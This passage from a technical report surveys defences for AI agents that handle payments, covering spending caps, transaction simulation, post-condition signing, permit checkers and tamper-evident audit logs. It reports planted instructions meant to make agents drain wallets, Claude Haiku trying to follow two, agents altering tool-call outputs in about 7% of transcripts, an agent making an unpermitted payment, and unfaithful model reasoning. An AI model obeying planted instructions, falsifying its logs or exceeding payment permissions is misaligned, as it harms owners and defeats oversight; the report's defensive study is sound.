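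The cost of a limit depends on the task. An agent that buys the same data every hour loses almost nothing from a short allowlist and a low cap. The owner of a trading agent has to weigh the extra profit from a higher cap against the extra money at risk. Suppose raising the cap in the earlier example from $2,000 to $5,000 a day would earn $10 more per day, or $3,650 a year. If a theft takes three days to discover, the maximum loss rises by $9,000, from $6,000 to $15,000. Assuming at most one theft a year and a thief who always takes the maximum, the higher cap pays for itself only if the yearly chance of theft is below about 41%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance for current agents, and some owners can't afford to lose $15,000 even if theft is unlikely.

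Alerts on unusual payments can help an owner detect theft sooner, which lets them set a higher cap without putting more money at risk. With a cap of $5,000 a day, an owner who notices a theft within one day loses at most $5,000, which is less than they could lose with the lower cap and a three-day delay.

People who are asked to approve many requests may start to approve them without reading, which security researchers call approval fatigue. This is plausible, but researchers don't seem to have measured it for payment agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats human error as a weak point in any security design, and its table links two of the eleven attacks to human error. Those cases show that people can approve harmful actions, but not that they did so because they received many requests.

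Liu and colleagues' decoy routers provide an indirect clue, since most of the coding sessions they exposed were running without human approval. The users may have switched approval off because they found it tiresome, but they may also have been working in isolated environments where mistakes did little harm. People who use untrusted routers are also probably less cautious than most.

The number of approval requests depends on what the agent does. DX Terminal Pro's agents averaged about four blockchain actions per vault per day, which an owner could review, though the delay would spoil some trades. If one request in 1,000 were fraudulent, that owner would see a fraudulent one about every 250 days and could easily stop paying attention. An agent that buys a reading every second would need 86,400 approvals a day, too many for a person to review.

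For most agents, it makes more sense to require human approval for rare events, such as a new recipient, a token approval or a change to the limits, and to rely on spending caps for routine payments. The approval request should show the recipient and amount in the transaction that the wallet will sign.

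## Checking a transaction before and during execution

A spending limit must be high enough for ordinary business, so a thief can still steal up to that limit. Owners can reduce this loss by checking each transaction and rejecting harmful ones. But a check made before signing relies on the state of the blockchain at that moment, and prices or a contract's code may change before the transaction runs.

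### Static rules, simulation and a second model

Static rules, such as allowlists and caps, are fast and predictable, but they don't calculate a transaction's outcome, so a swap on an approved exchange passes whether the agent gets a fair price or almost nothing.

Simulation software calculates the outcome of an unsigned transaction by running it on a copy of the current blockchain state and comparing the wallet's balances before and after. If a function named "claim" would send the wallet's ether to a stranger, the comparison shows the loss.

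Most wallets depend on a few companies for the blockchain data behind the preview. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* points out that a compromised provider could make a theft look harmless in the preview. After two years of simulating users' transactions, Persson (2024) explained in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly* that contracts can also behave differently in a simulation and that some outcomes depend on randomness.

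A second language model can compare the transaction with the owner's request and reject one that doesn't fit, even if it breaks no rule. The evidence for such reviewers is limited. *DeepTx* (Liu, Li and Li, 2025) tested language models, by default GPT-4o, on 12 phishing transactions. The models were given each transaction's simulated effects, the code of the web page that produced it, and blacklists of known scams. They caught 89% of the phishing transactions on average, but only 22% with the simulated effects alone. An agent that builds its own transactions may have no web page to inspect. The test also included only two harmless transactions, too few to measure false alarms.

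The three checks can support each other. In *ChainClaw*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that combines them, then removed parts of it. One task included an instruction meant to make the agent drain its owner's wallet.

| Checks in use | Illegal operations blocked |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 0% |
| Simulation and rules | 60% |
| Rules and model review | 65% |
| All three | 100% |

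The complete system scored perfectly on all seven tasks in Wei and colleagues' own benchmark, so the tasks were too easy to show its limits. The tests of payments and swaps also stopped before the agent signed or broadcast anything, so they could not reveal failures that occur between the check and the execution.

### When the blockchain changes after the check

State drift is a change in the blockchain between checking a transaction and executing it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the more general problem of a language-model agent reading something in one step and acting on it in a later step, after someone has changed it. This problem has had little attention even outside finance. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found only two papers on it.

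Front-running is the best-known cause on blockchains. On Ethereum, transactions usually wait in a public queue called the mempool, and anyone can pay a higher fee to go first. Suppose a trading pool holds 2.5 million USDC and 1,000 WETH, a token worth one ether, so that a WETH costs $2,500. An agent wants to swap 10,000 USDC, and the simulation shows that it will receive about 3.98 WETH. Ignoring fees, an attacker could exploit the swap as follows:

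1. The attacker sees the pending swap and buys 36.4 WETH first, for about 94,400 USDC. This raises the price.
2. The agent's swap goes through at the higher price and brings in only 3.7 WETH.
3. The attacker sells the 36.4 WETH for about 95,100 USDC, making a profit of roughly $700 at the agent's expense.

Traders call this a sandwich attack. A 0.3% pool fee on each of the attacker's trades would reduce the profit by about $570, so small or well-protected swaps are often not worth attacking.

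A contract's behavior can change after an agent checks a transaction but before the transaction executes. Many contracts pass each call on to a second contract, which an administrator can replace. A dishonest administrator can wait until the agent has checked a swap, then replace the second contract with one that keeps the money. Some tokens also charge a fee on every transfer, and the token's owner may be able to raise it from 1% to 90% just after the check.

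Attackers have stolen money from people, though not from agents, by changing a contract's state between simulation and signing. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that offered a small payment in ether. The victim's wallet simulated claiming the payment and showed a tiny gain. The attackers then changed the contract's state, and about 30 seconds later the victim signed a transaction that took 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895. A fresh simulation just before signing would probably have shown the loss.

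A check before signing would not have prevented a theft on Solana described in Blockaid's *Dissecting TOCTOU Attacks*. The attacker already had the user's signed transaction when they changed the state. They submitted the transaction seven blocks later, within seconds, and took about $3,000 in tokens. Private channels such as Flashbots Protect hide a transaction from front-runners, but the administrator of a malicious contract can change the contract without seeing pending transactions.

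An agent that cancelled a transaction whenever anything had changed would cancel nearly everything, because a blockchain's state changes with every block. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measured how often different guards block harmless updates by agents to ordinary databases. All the guards prevented every unsafe update, but their results on 1,600 harmless ones differed greatly. A guard that tested only the condition that mattered blocked none, one that compared version numbers blocked 80%, and a coarser guard blocked all of them. For a swap, the condition that matters is how much the wallet receives.

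### How Proof-Gated Signing works

*Proof-Gated Signing*, which the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh published in September 2026, applies this idea to the whole wallet. It uses post-conditions, which are conditions that the wallet tests at the end of a transaction. If one fails, the wallet cancels the entire transaction. A guard outside the agent handles each proposal in five steps:

1. It simulates the transaction on a copy of the blockchain.
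2. It extracts the effects on the wallet, including balance changes, payments, leftover token approvals and changes of ownership. It refuses the transaction if value goes to an unlisted account, an untrusted contract keeps an approval, a contract that the wallet owns changes hands, or a token without a known price moves.
3. It tests whether the loss is acceptable at every price within a band around the current one.
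4. It derives post-conditions from the simulated result, and tests whether every outcome that meets them would also be acceptable.
5. It signs a single call containing the transaction and the post-conditions. The wallet's contract either completes the transaction and meets every condition, or cancels it all.

The policy in steps 3 and 4 depends on two quantities. For each asset a, let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance, pₐ the price, and πₐ the amount paid to approved payees. The unexplained loss L and the outflow V are

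L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ) pₐ

L is the value that left the wallet without coming back as another asset or reaching an approved payee. V is the value that the agent gave up in trades. A transaction is acceptable if

L ≤ sV + f

earlier losses + L ≤ session budget

In Ghosh's tests, s was 3%, f was $25 and the budget was $5,000 per session. The first condition lets the agent pay normal trading costs, and the second limits the total cost of many transactions.

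In the swap above, the agent sends 10,000 USDC and the simulation shows 3.98 WETH coming back. The guard allows the amount received to fall by 1%, so the post-condition requires at least 0.99 × 3.98 = 3.9402 WETH. The price band is 0.5% in each direction. The worst case is therefore that a USDC is really worth $1.005 and a WETH only $2,487.50:

worst loss = 10,000 × $1.005 − 3.9402 × $2,487.50 = $248.75

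limit = 3% × $10,050 + $25 = $326.50

The worst loss is under the limit, so the guard signs. If a front-runner then reduces the amount received to 3.7 WETH, the post-condition fails and the wallet cancels the swap. The agent keeps its 10,000 USDC and loses only the transaction fee.

A less favourable swap may pass only if the guard drops the 1% tolerance. For example, if the simulation showed 3.92 WETH, the minimum with the tolerance would be 3.8808 WETH and the worst loss would be $396.51, which is too much. The guard then tries again with a minimum of exactly 3.92 WETH. This lowers the worst loss to $299, so the guard signs, but the wallet will cancel the swap if the price worsens at all.

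The guard looks for a price and an outcome that would break the policy, using an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. If no such pair exists, the policy holds for the whole range. Ghosh acknowledges that simply checking the extreme values, as above, would be enough for this policy. The solver would be more useful for complicated rules, such as limits on several related assets.

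Exchanges already let traders set a minimum amount to receive, but the agent chooses this minimum, and a misled agent may set it to zero. The minimum also covers only the token being bought, so a transaction could meet it while sending a different token to an attacker. The guard's conditions on every tracked balance would prevent this.

### The guarantee and what it assumes

If the solver finds no violation and the transaction completes, the transaction's actual result satisfies the loss policy at every price in the band. Approved payees also receive at least the amounts credited to them, the checked token approvals stay within their caps, and owned contracts keep their owners. These guarantees hold no matter how the blockchain changed after the simulation. Nobody can change anything between the swap and the final test because both happen within one transaction.

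The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The guard controls the signing key, so the agent can't sign on its own.
- The code of the guard and the wallet's contract works correctly.
- The tokens it tracks report their balances truthfully.
- The true prices lie within the band around the oracle's prices.
- The policy expresses what the owner wants.

A manipulated oracle would therefore weaken the guarantee. In the false-price example from lending, where the price quadrupled, a 0.5% band around the false price would exclude the true price.

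The guarantee also leaves out NFTs and other assets that the guard doesn't track, as well as messages that the wallet signs outside a transaction. Some details, such as ether that moves between contracts within a transaction, are checked only in the simulation and could change afterwards.

### The 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the guard on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios, with ten variants of each type, using a test wallet that held about $1.85 million in simulated assets. Independently of the guard's policy, a scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, an attacker gained more than a dollar, more than a dollar of value was destroyed, or the wallet lost ownership of its vault. The table uses the results for each type to separate the 50 attacks that relied on state drift from the other 90.

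| Defence | Drift attacks prevented (of 50) | Other attacks prevented (of 90) | All attacks prevented | Harmless transactions passed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 10 | 90 | 71.4% | 100 |
| Simulation and loss policy | 0 | 81 | 57.9% | 117 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 50 | 81 | 93.6% | 117 |

Post-conditions account for the entire difference between the last two rows. In 40 of the drift attacks, the wallet cancelled the transaction. In the other ten, the attacker read the post-conditions in the mempool and tried to front-run the transaction as far as they allowed, but found no profitable trade. The same attacker took $13,300 to $32,300 per scenario from an unprotected wallet. With deeper pools or a wider tolerance, the attacker might profit despite the post-conditions. In general, such an attacker can take up to about 1% of what the wallet should receive, or roughly $100 in the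 example swap.

The allowlist did surprisingly well because most of the attacks used contracts that were not on it. It also refused ten harmless swaps on an unlisted exchange. The results for each type suggest that the allowlist and Proof-Gated Signing together would have stopped all 140 attacks but also refused 20 harmless transactions.

Proof-Gated Signing failed only against nine variants of a slow drain. In this attack, the agent makes 20 to 30 swaps on a malicious exchange that keeps about 1.8% of each, which the policy allows for a single transaction. The session budget capped losses at $4,530 to $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. An attacker who can start a new session gets a new budget, so an owner also needs a limit that lasts longer than a session.

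One person designed the guard, the attacks and the harmless transactions, so the 93.6% prevention rate doesn't estimate how many real attacks the guard would stop. The published confidence interval of 88 to 97% treats the scenarios as a random sample of attacks, which they are not. Ghosh did add attacks aimed at the guard's weak points, and an independent audit of the first draft found a serious flaw. The guard counted the amount the wallet sent as the amount the payee received, so a token's owner could raise its transfer fee after the check and divert 30 to 90% of a payment. The corrected version stops this attack by testing the amount received. With that test switched off, all ten variants of the attack succeed and overall prevention falls to 86.4%.

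A second run reproduced all 1,300 results exactly, which shows that the code is consistent. However, the attacks were less realistic because the pools were simplified and the oracle's prices never moved. Ghosh also did not measure how often drift affects real transactions, so the value of closing this gap is uncertain.

### What the protection costs

The post-conditions added a median of 41,100 units of gas to a transaction, or 46%. With ether at $2,500, that costs about 10 cents when Ethereum's fees are low and $3 when they are high. This is small for a $10,000 swap but far too much for a payment of less than a cent, although networks such as Base are much cheaper. The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds to decide using a local copy of the blockchain, and would be slower with a remote data provider.

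The guard also rejected three harmless transactions, all swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000. They would have cost 2.2 to 2.6% at current prices, which is under the 3% limit, but would not have stayed under it at the worst prices in the band.

Long sessions are a bigger problem because ordinary trading costs count towards the $5,000 budget. In five sessions of 40 random harmless transactions, 183 of the 200 went through. Three of the sessions ran out of budget after 23 to 31 transactions. When nothing brought the pools' prices back into line with the oracle, only 155 went through. An owner who trades often would need a larger budget, which would also allow a larger slow drain.

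### A model reviewer in the same tests

Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the proposed transactions in 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. In one version, Claude received the owner's task and the decoded calls. In the other, it also received the simulated effects. Both versions prevented 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing on the same scenarios. Although the two totals were equal, the results differed greatly between types of attack. Each row in the table below covers five scenarios.

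| Attack | Prevented by reviewer | Prevented by reviewer with simulation | Prevented by Proof-Gated Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange that pays out 1% of the quoted amount | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Front-running of a swap with no minimum | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Contract upgraded after the check | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Token fee raised after the check | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Deposit into a fake bridge | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow drain | 0 | 0 | 1 |

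The simulation exposed the dishonest exchange but made the reviewer more likely to approve the upgrade attack. The reviewer approved two of the five upgrade attack cases without the simulation and all five with it, because the contract was still harmless when the simulation ran. Five cases are too few to measure the size of this effect, but the cause is clear. An owner who gives a reviewer simulation results should also tell it when the simulation ran and which contracts can change.

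The reviewer's one advantage over the guard was that it recognised a large swap with no minimum as risky before anyone had front-run it. But without a simulation, it also refused every harmless swap of that kind, whereas Proof-Gated Signing added its own minimum and passed them. The simulation raised the reviewer's pass rate for all harmless transactions from 85% to 98%.

The guard also refused the fake-bridge deposits that both Claude models proposed in the 20 wallet-agent trials mentioned earlier. Six of the ten tasks in those trials contained planted instructions. Claude Haiku reported trying to follow two of these instructions, one to approve a malicious contract and the other to hand over ownership of the vault, but a safety filter in its software blocked the calls before they reached the guard. The models had information that they were working on a test blockchain, which may have made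 them more or less careful than usual.

The guard refused the fake bridge, but it would also refuse a genuine one, because both take money without returning anything within the same transaction. An owner who wants to use bridges has to add them to a list, and protection against fake ones then depends on the quality of that list.

### Permissions that outlast the payment

Proof-Gated Signing cannot test messages that a wallet signs outside a transaction. A common example is a permit, which lets someone else spend the wallet's tokens. A permit's deadline limits only when someone can submit it. Once submitted, the permit creates an approval that never expires. Even if the permit names the right shop and amount, the shop, or a thief with the shop's key, can use that approval to send the tokens anywhere.

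You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, built a checker called Closure for such messages. The owner's permission, or mandate, consists of a blockchain c, a token a, a set of allowed payees Y, a maximum total κ and a period from t₀ to t₁:

M = (c, a, Y, κ, [t₀, t₁])

Let Auth(σ) be all the sequences of transfers that anyone holding the signed message σ could cause, and ⟦M⟧ the sequences that the mandate allows. The wallet should sign only if

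Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧

A simulation runs just one of the sequences in Auth(σ). For a permit, it shows no change in balance at all.

The researchers generated 2,130 messages and transactions and tested them by running almost 63,000 sequences of actions on local copies of the contracts. They found that 1,680 of the messages and transactions allowed forbidden transfers.

| Check | Harmful items accepted (of 1,680) |
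|---|---|
| Simulation | 840 |
| Simulation and a test for leftover approvals | 630 |
| Allowlist of addresses, with limits on amounts | 646 |
| Closure | 0 |

Closure also accepted all 450 harmless items, whereas the allowlist rejected 108. In one harmful case, a permit for 285.09 USDC passed the simulation and the allowlist, and the test attacker spent the money 30 days after the mandate expired.

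An x402 facilitator compares a payment with the terms that the seller sent, so its check does not protect the owner from a dishonest seller who asks for the wrong amount or gives a different address. When the seller wrote the terms, the check accepted 690 of the 780 harmful items it applied to. Even when the terms matched the owner's mandate, it accepted 120, mostly because it did not have the mandate's expiry time.

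You et al. wrote both the checker and the attacks, so they could have overlooked the same problem in both. They therefore also used a standard testing program that composes its own sequences of actions. In a sample of 71 items, the program found forbidden transfers for 49 of the 56 harmful items and for none of the items Closure had accepted. Closure relies on a list of contracts with trusted code. The generated messages also don't show how often sellers or agents would request a dangerous one. The check takes at most 12 microseconds for a typical message, which is too short a delay to justify omitting it.

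The usual x402 authorisation can pass this test, but it doesn't control who submits the payment. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98.7% of 26,653 sampled USDC authorisations on Base used a method that lets anyone holding the signature submit the payment. The money still goes to the right recipient, but this method allows the early submission that Li and colleagues tested. The sample doesn't show how often anyone has exploited this.

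### Other guards with measured results

A trade can also lose money without an attacker or any state drift, because it is too large for the pool. In a pool that keeps the product of its balances constant and charges a 0.3% fee, a swap equal to a tenth of the pool's balance returns about 9.3% less than it would at the starting price, and one equal to half returns 33.5% less. Setting a minimum output based on the exchange's quote doesn't help, because the quote already includes this loss. Proof-Gated Signing would reject both swaps because it compares the result with an outside price.

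*DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often overlook this distinction. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini were given 87 requests for trades and other blockchain tasks. With ordinary prompts, each model produced 14 to 19 trades that lost more than 5% in this way. A prompt that asked for safety removed these trades, but many of the resulting plans were incomplete.

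The researchers then added Koan-Safe, which inserts missing protections such as a limit on price impact. On the same saved plans, it reduced the number of unsafe trades from 14–17 to zero. However, it kept any limit the model had already set, even one of 50%. In a separate test of 36 combinations, this let two unsafe trades through until the researchers added a fixed maximum of 3%. Ambiguous units also caused problems, since a limit written as 0.5 could mean 0.5% or 50%.

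*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) tests a defence against changes to the transaction itself. An independent program checks each request and issues a single-use token valid only for that exact recipient, amount and payment network. The software that executes the payment verifies the token again. All 36 scripted attacks succeeded against an agent with no checks, 20 succeeded when the agent's own software did the checking, and none succeeded against the token system. The test used no language model, and the result mostly follows from the design, since a token for one recipient can't authorise a payment to another. The token system would not stop a front-runner, who leaves the request unchanged.

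Limits at execution can also reduce the damage from attacks that get through. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of bitcoin and ether futures prices from the exchange Binance, with and without a guard that limited position size, trading frequency and slippage (price movement between the order and the trade). The share of attacks that got past the guard fell only from 100% to 72.8%, but the largest fall in the account's value shrank from 46.4% to 3.2%. Smaller positions lose less in any falling market, so the smaller loss doesn't show that the guard could detect attacks. Several of the researchers work for a trading company, and the test did not involve a blockchain.

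The tests differ too much to rank the guards by score, but they show which post-check changes each guard could stop.

| Guard | Test material | Changes after the check that it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTx | 14 transactions | None |
| ChainClaw | 7 tasks | None tested |
| Koan-Safe | 87 requests | Price movement, through a minimum amount |
| Authority–Inference Separation | 48 scripted cases | Alteration or reuse of the request |
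| Survivability-Aware Execution (Borjigin and colleagues' guard) | 3 months of futures prices | Price movement, through slippage limits |
| Closure | 2,130 generated items | Later misuse of a signed permission |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 260 scripted scenarios | Any change that breaks its post-conditions |

Only DeepTx used attacks from outside sources: seven real phishing cases and five attacks from a public training site. The other teams tested their guards against attacks they had designed themselves.

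## Reconstructing why an agent decided as it did

An owner who finds a strange payment, or an examiner who reviews a refused loan, wants to know what happened, what information the agent had beforehand, whether it broke a rule, and why it chose as it did. A public blockchain records only what happened, and only for transactions that reached it.

### What the blockchain answers

| Question | What the blockchain shows | What else an auditor needs |
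|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Every confirmed payment, with its amount, accounts and time | Refusals, failed attempts and actions off the blockchain |
| What did the agent see? | Prices and balances at that moment, but not whether the agent read them | The full context |
| Did it break a rule? | Nothing, unless a smart contract enforces the rule | The rule in force, any approval, and the details the rule refers to |
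| Why did it choose this? | Nothing | Repeated trials with changed inputs |

In OpenAI's test-wallet incident, for example, only the company's own logs could show that the model had no permission to make the payment.

A log can have many entries and still not show whether an agent followed a particular rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible verdicts on an action: it complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. For example, if a rule requires the owner's approval but the log doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the action complied.

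Separate logs can also hide a breach that no single agent committed. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one spends $45,000 while the other spends $60,000. Each agent's log shows a purchase within the budget, but the two purchases together exceed it by $5,000. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, uses this example to argue for a central component that has access to the whole budget, accepts or rejects each proposal, and logs the rule that each rejected proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that the design enforces its rules and logs every decision, but the proof does not cover badly written rules or false information from outside.

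To make a general claim such as "a person approves every external email" checkable, a firm has to state in advance which version of the rule applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records would settle it, and who writes those records (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). In Zhao's invented example, the rule requires an approved permission that names the recipient and the attachment. Before one email was sent, the user clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the authorisation server had issued no such permission. If the server's log is complete, that email alone disproves the claim. The firm can't determine whether another email followed the rule because it lost the server's log for that hour. By the same reasoning, a payment approval should name the exact recipient and amount.

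Zhao also points out that no log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. An auditor therefore has to compare the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write, and for payments the blockchain is a good one. Every transfer from the agent's address should appear in the log, and every logged transfer should appear on the blockchain. The comparison would miss a payment from an address that the auditor doesn't know about, such as the account that OpenAI's model borrowed.

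### Why a model's explanation may be wrong

Asking an agent why it made a payment may not reveal the actual reason, because a language model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches what drove the choice. An explanation written after the choice cannot have caused it, and even reasoning written beforehand, which may have influenced the choice, can leave out other influences.

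*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. Two models answered multiple-choice questions, some of which contained a hint at an answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A plausible chain of reasoning can therefore omit the deciding factor. Both models date from early 2025 and neither was handling money, so these rates don't carry over to current trading agents.

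In a study of deployed trading agents, Barton and colleagues compared assets that just made the agents' list of fast risers with assets that just missed it, and showed that the list itself influenced purchases. Reading the agents' explanations one at a time would not have revealed this effect. An agent could truthfully say it bought an asset because the price had risen, even though assets that just missed the list had risen almost as much.

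An auditor can run a similar comparison on a single payment, given the recorded context and access to the same model. If x is a suspicious item in the context c, such as a saved memory, its effect on the payment a is

effect of x = P(a | c) − P(a | c without x)

If the agent makes the payment in 60 of 100 runs with the memory and in 2 of 100 runs without it, the memory raised the probability of the payment by about 58 percentage points, give or take 10. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the agent's own account, which is still useful for deciding which items to remove first.

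### How many tests an error rate requires

Because an agent chooses probabilistically, a few correct decisions say little about how often it goes wrong. If the true error rate is ε, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs enough clean trials that a rate of 0.1% would produce such a run at most 5% of the time:

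(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 4,740 trials to reach the same conclusion. Even an error rate of 0.1% would have made about 300 of the roughly 300,000 transactions in DX Terminal Pro wrong.

Small tests support much weaker conclusions. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls, blocked all 48 attacks in a test. Researchers had selected those attacks, but even if they were a random sample, blocking all 48 would only rule out failure rates above about 6%.

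The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 30 situations 100 times each gives 3,000 results, but they provide little evidence of how the agent would act in a 31st situation. A new model version or a change to the standing instructions can make the old results irrelevant.

An attacker defeats the inference altogether by choosing the inputs. A measured error rate is an average over the situations in the test:

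ε = Σ D(c) × P(error | c)

where D(c) is how often situation c occurs. Suppose an agent always fails in one situation in 100,000 and never fails otherwise. A test of 3,000 random situations has a 97% chance of finding no error, and the tester would correctly conclude that the average rate is below 0.1%. But an attacker who discovers the bad situation can create it every time, so the error rate under attack is 100%.

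Choi and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agent resisted almost all planted instructions but acted on about half of the forged facts. A tester who had tried only planted instructions would have thought it almost immune to manipulation, and more random trials would not correct this mistake. Testers therefore also need people or programs that search for failures, and should report results separately for each type of attack.

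### How a log can reveal tampering

An auditor testing a past decision relies on the log being unchanged, but the firm that keeps the log may have a reason to change it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines several standard techniques so that outsiders can detect changes.

A **hash chain** links the entries, because each one includes the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it:

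eᵢ.prev = H(eᵢ₋₁)

Each log entry stores a fingerprint of the previous entry, so if someone changes a logged payment from 500 USDC to 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. The chain alone does not protect the last entry, because no entry follows it. Someone who controls the whole log can also hide a change by recalculating every later fingerprint, unless an outsider has a copy of one of the originals.

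Signatures show which key approved an entry, so someone without the key can't forge one. They don't help once an attacker has taken over the machine that signs.

A **Merkle tree** combines a batch of entries into one hash, called the root. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until only the root is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100, the firm gives the auditor that entry and seven hashes, and can keep the other 99 entries private.

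**Anchoring** puts the root on a public blockchain. The Flight Recorder first combines the Merkle root Mₜ of each batch with the previous anchored value:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

A missing batch breaks the sequence. Only 32-byte hashes go on the blockchain, not the entries. Once the network has confirmed a batch's anchor, the firm cannot replace that batch without producing a different root.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. The table shows how often each setup detected the tampering.

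| Tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | All, with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different versions to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry. Anchoring was needed to catch a firm that kept two versions of its log, because each version was internally consistent. The results follow from the mathematics, so testing ten positions is enough to check that the code works, but the test doesn't measure how often real tampering would succeed.

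### What tamper-evident logs cost

The Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per action, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Anchoring 100,000 actions in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network such as Base, or 0.0023 cents per action. On Ethereum's main network, it would cost $6,885 at the fees the researchers assumed. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for undetected tampering. At one action per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of recent entries unanchored, and a batch of 1,000 up to about 17 minutes.

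Aegis does more work for each action. It intercepts a tool call before it runs, checks it against rules, allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and then writes a signed entry to a hash chain. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, with 99% of calls delayed by at most about 23 milliseconds. A model usually takes a second or more to respond, so the added delay is negligible. Aegis also wrongly stopped or held 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which could cost a trading agent more than the delay. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, and they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a working system.

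The structure of log entries matters as well as their protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log of a simulated attack for the safety check on one harmful action and got 79 matches, of which only one was relevant. When the log had a separate field for safety checks, the search returned only the right entry. The researchers chose both the failures and the searches, so real investigations may benefit less.

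### A false entry stays false

All these techniques protect a log entry whether or not it is true. Suppose an agent's software records that the owner approved a payment of 500 USDC, although the owner never saw it. The hash chain, signature and anchor will prove that the entry has not changed since it was recorded, but not that the owner approved the payment. An auditor who takes "tamper-evident" to mean "true" may trust the false entry more than if it were in an ordinary log.

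False log entries can come from outside or from the agent itself. A malicious router like the one in Luo and colleagues' experiments can cause a false entry by altering a command before the agent's software logs it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The investigators found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Software that the agent can't modify should therefore write the log, preferably at the point where the wallet receives a request.

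Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the Flight Recorder doesn't record actions that bypass it, and that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine can't be trusted. An anchor also doesn't preserve the log's contents. If the firm loses the only copy, the blockchain can be used to prove that a record existed, but not what was in it.

### A mortgage decision by four agents

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe an invented mortgage application that shows how honest, detailed logs can still leave an examiner guessing. Four agents handle a request for $340,000:

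1. The credit agent finds a credit score of 738 and estimates from the applicant's stated income that debt payments take up 32% of it.
2. The income agent verifies an annual income of $118,000 and recalculates the debt share as 35.3%.
3. The property agent obtains a valuation of $398,000, so the loan is 85.4% of the property's value.
4. The underwriting agent approves the loan on the condition that the applicant takes out mortgage insurance.

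Each agent writes to its own database. Six months later, an examiner can match the four entries by application number, but the databases do not record which findings each agent received from the others. The rise in the debt-to-income ratio from 32% to 35.3% may mean that the applicant overstated their income. The examiner has to infer the stated income because the credit agent's database has no field for it. If both agents used the same monthly debts, the stated income was about $130,000, or $12,000 more than the verified figure. In their scenario, Nguyen and colleagues assume that reconstructing one such file would take 4.5 hours instead of half an hour, but they did not measure this.

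The gaps in this example suggest a minimum record for a credit decision.

| Record | What the examiner could check |
|---|---|
| One application number for all agents | Which entries belong together |
| Each input, with its source, time and document hash, including values that an agent later replaced | The stated income behind the 32% |
| Hashes of the earlier reports that each agent received | Whether the underwriting agent had the verified figure |
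| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Which system made the decision |
| The rule's version, and the result of each test | Whether 35.3% was below the limit of 43% |
| Retries, exceptions and human approvals | Whether someone repeated the process until it approved the loan |
| The decision and terms, with the main reasons for any refusal | Whether the notice to the applicant was accurate |
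| The transaction that paid out the loan, if it was on a blockchain | Whether the payment matched the approved terms |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a shorter list for agents in general: who acted, with what authority, on which resources, under which policy and with what result. Records of a loan decision should also include the inputs and the links between reports, because a dispute is likely to concern the facts behind the decision. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, including those that score consumers' credit. But as Zhao notes, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

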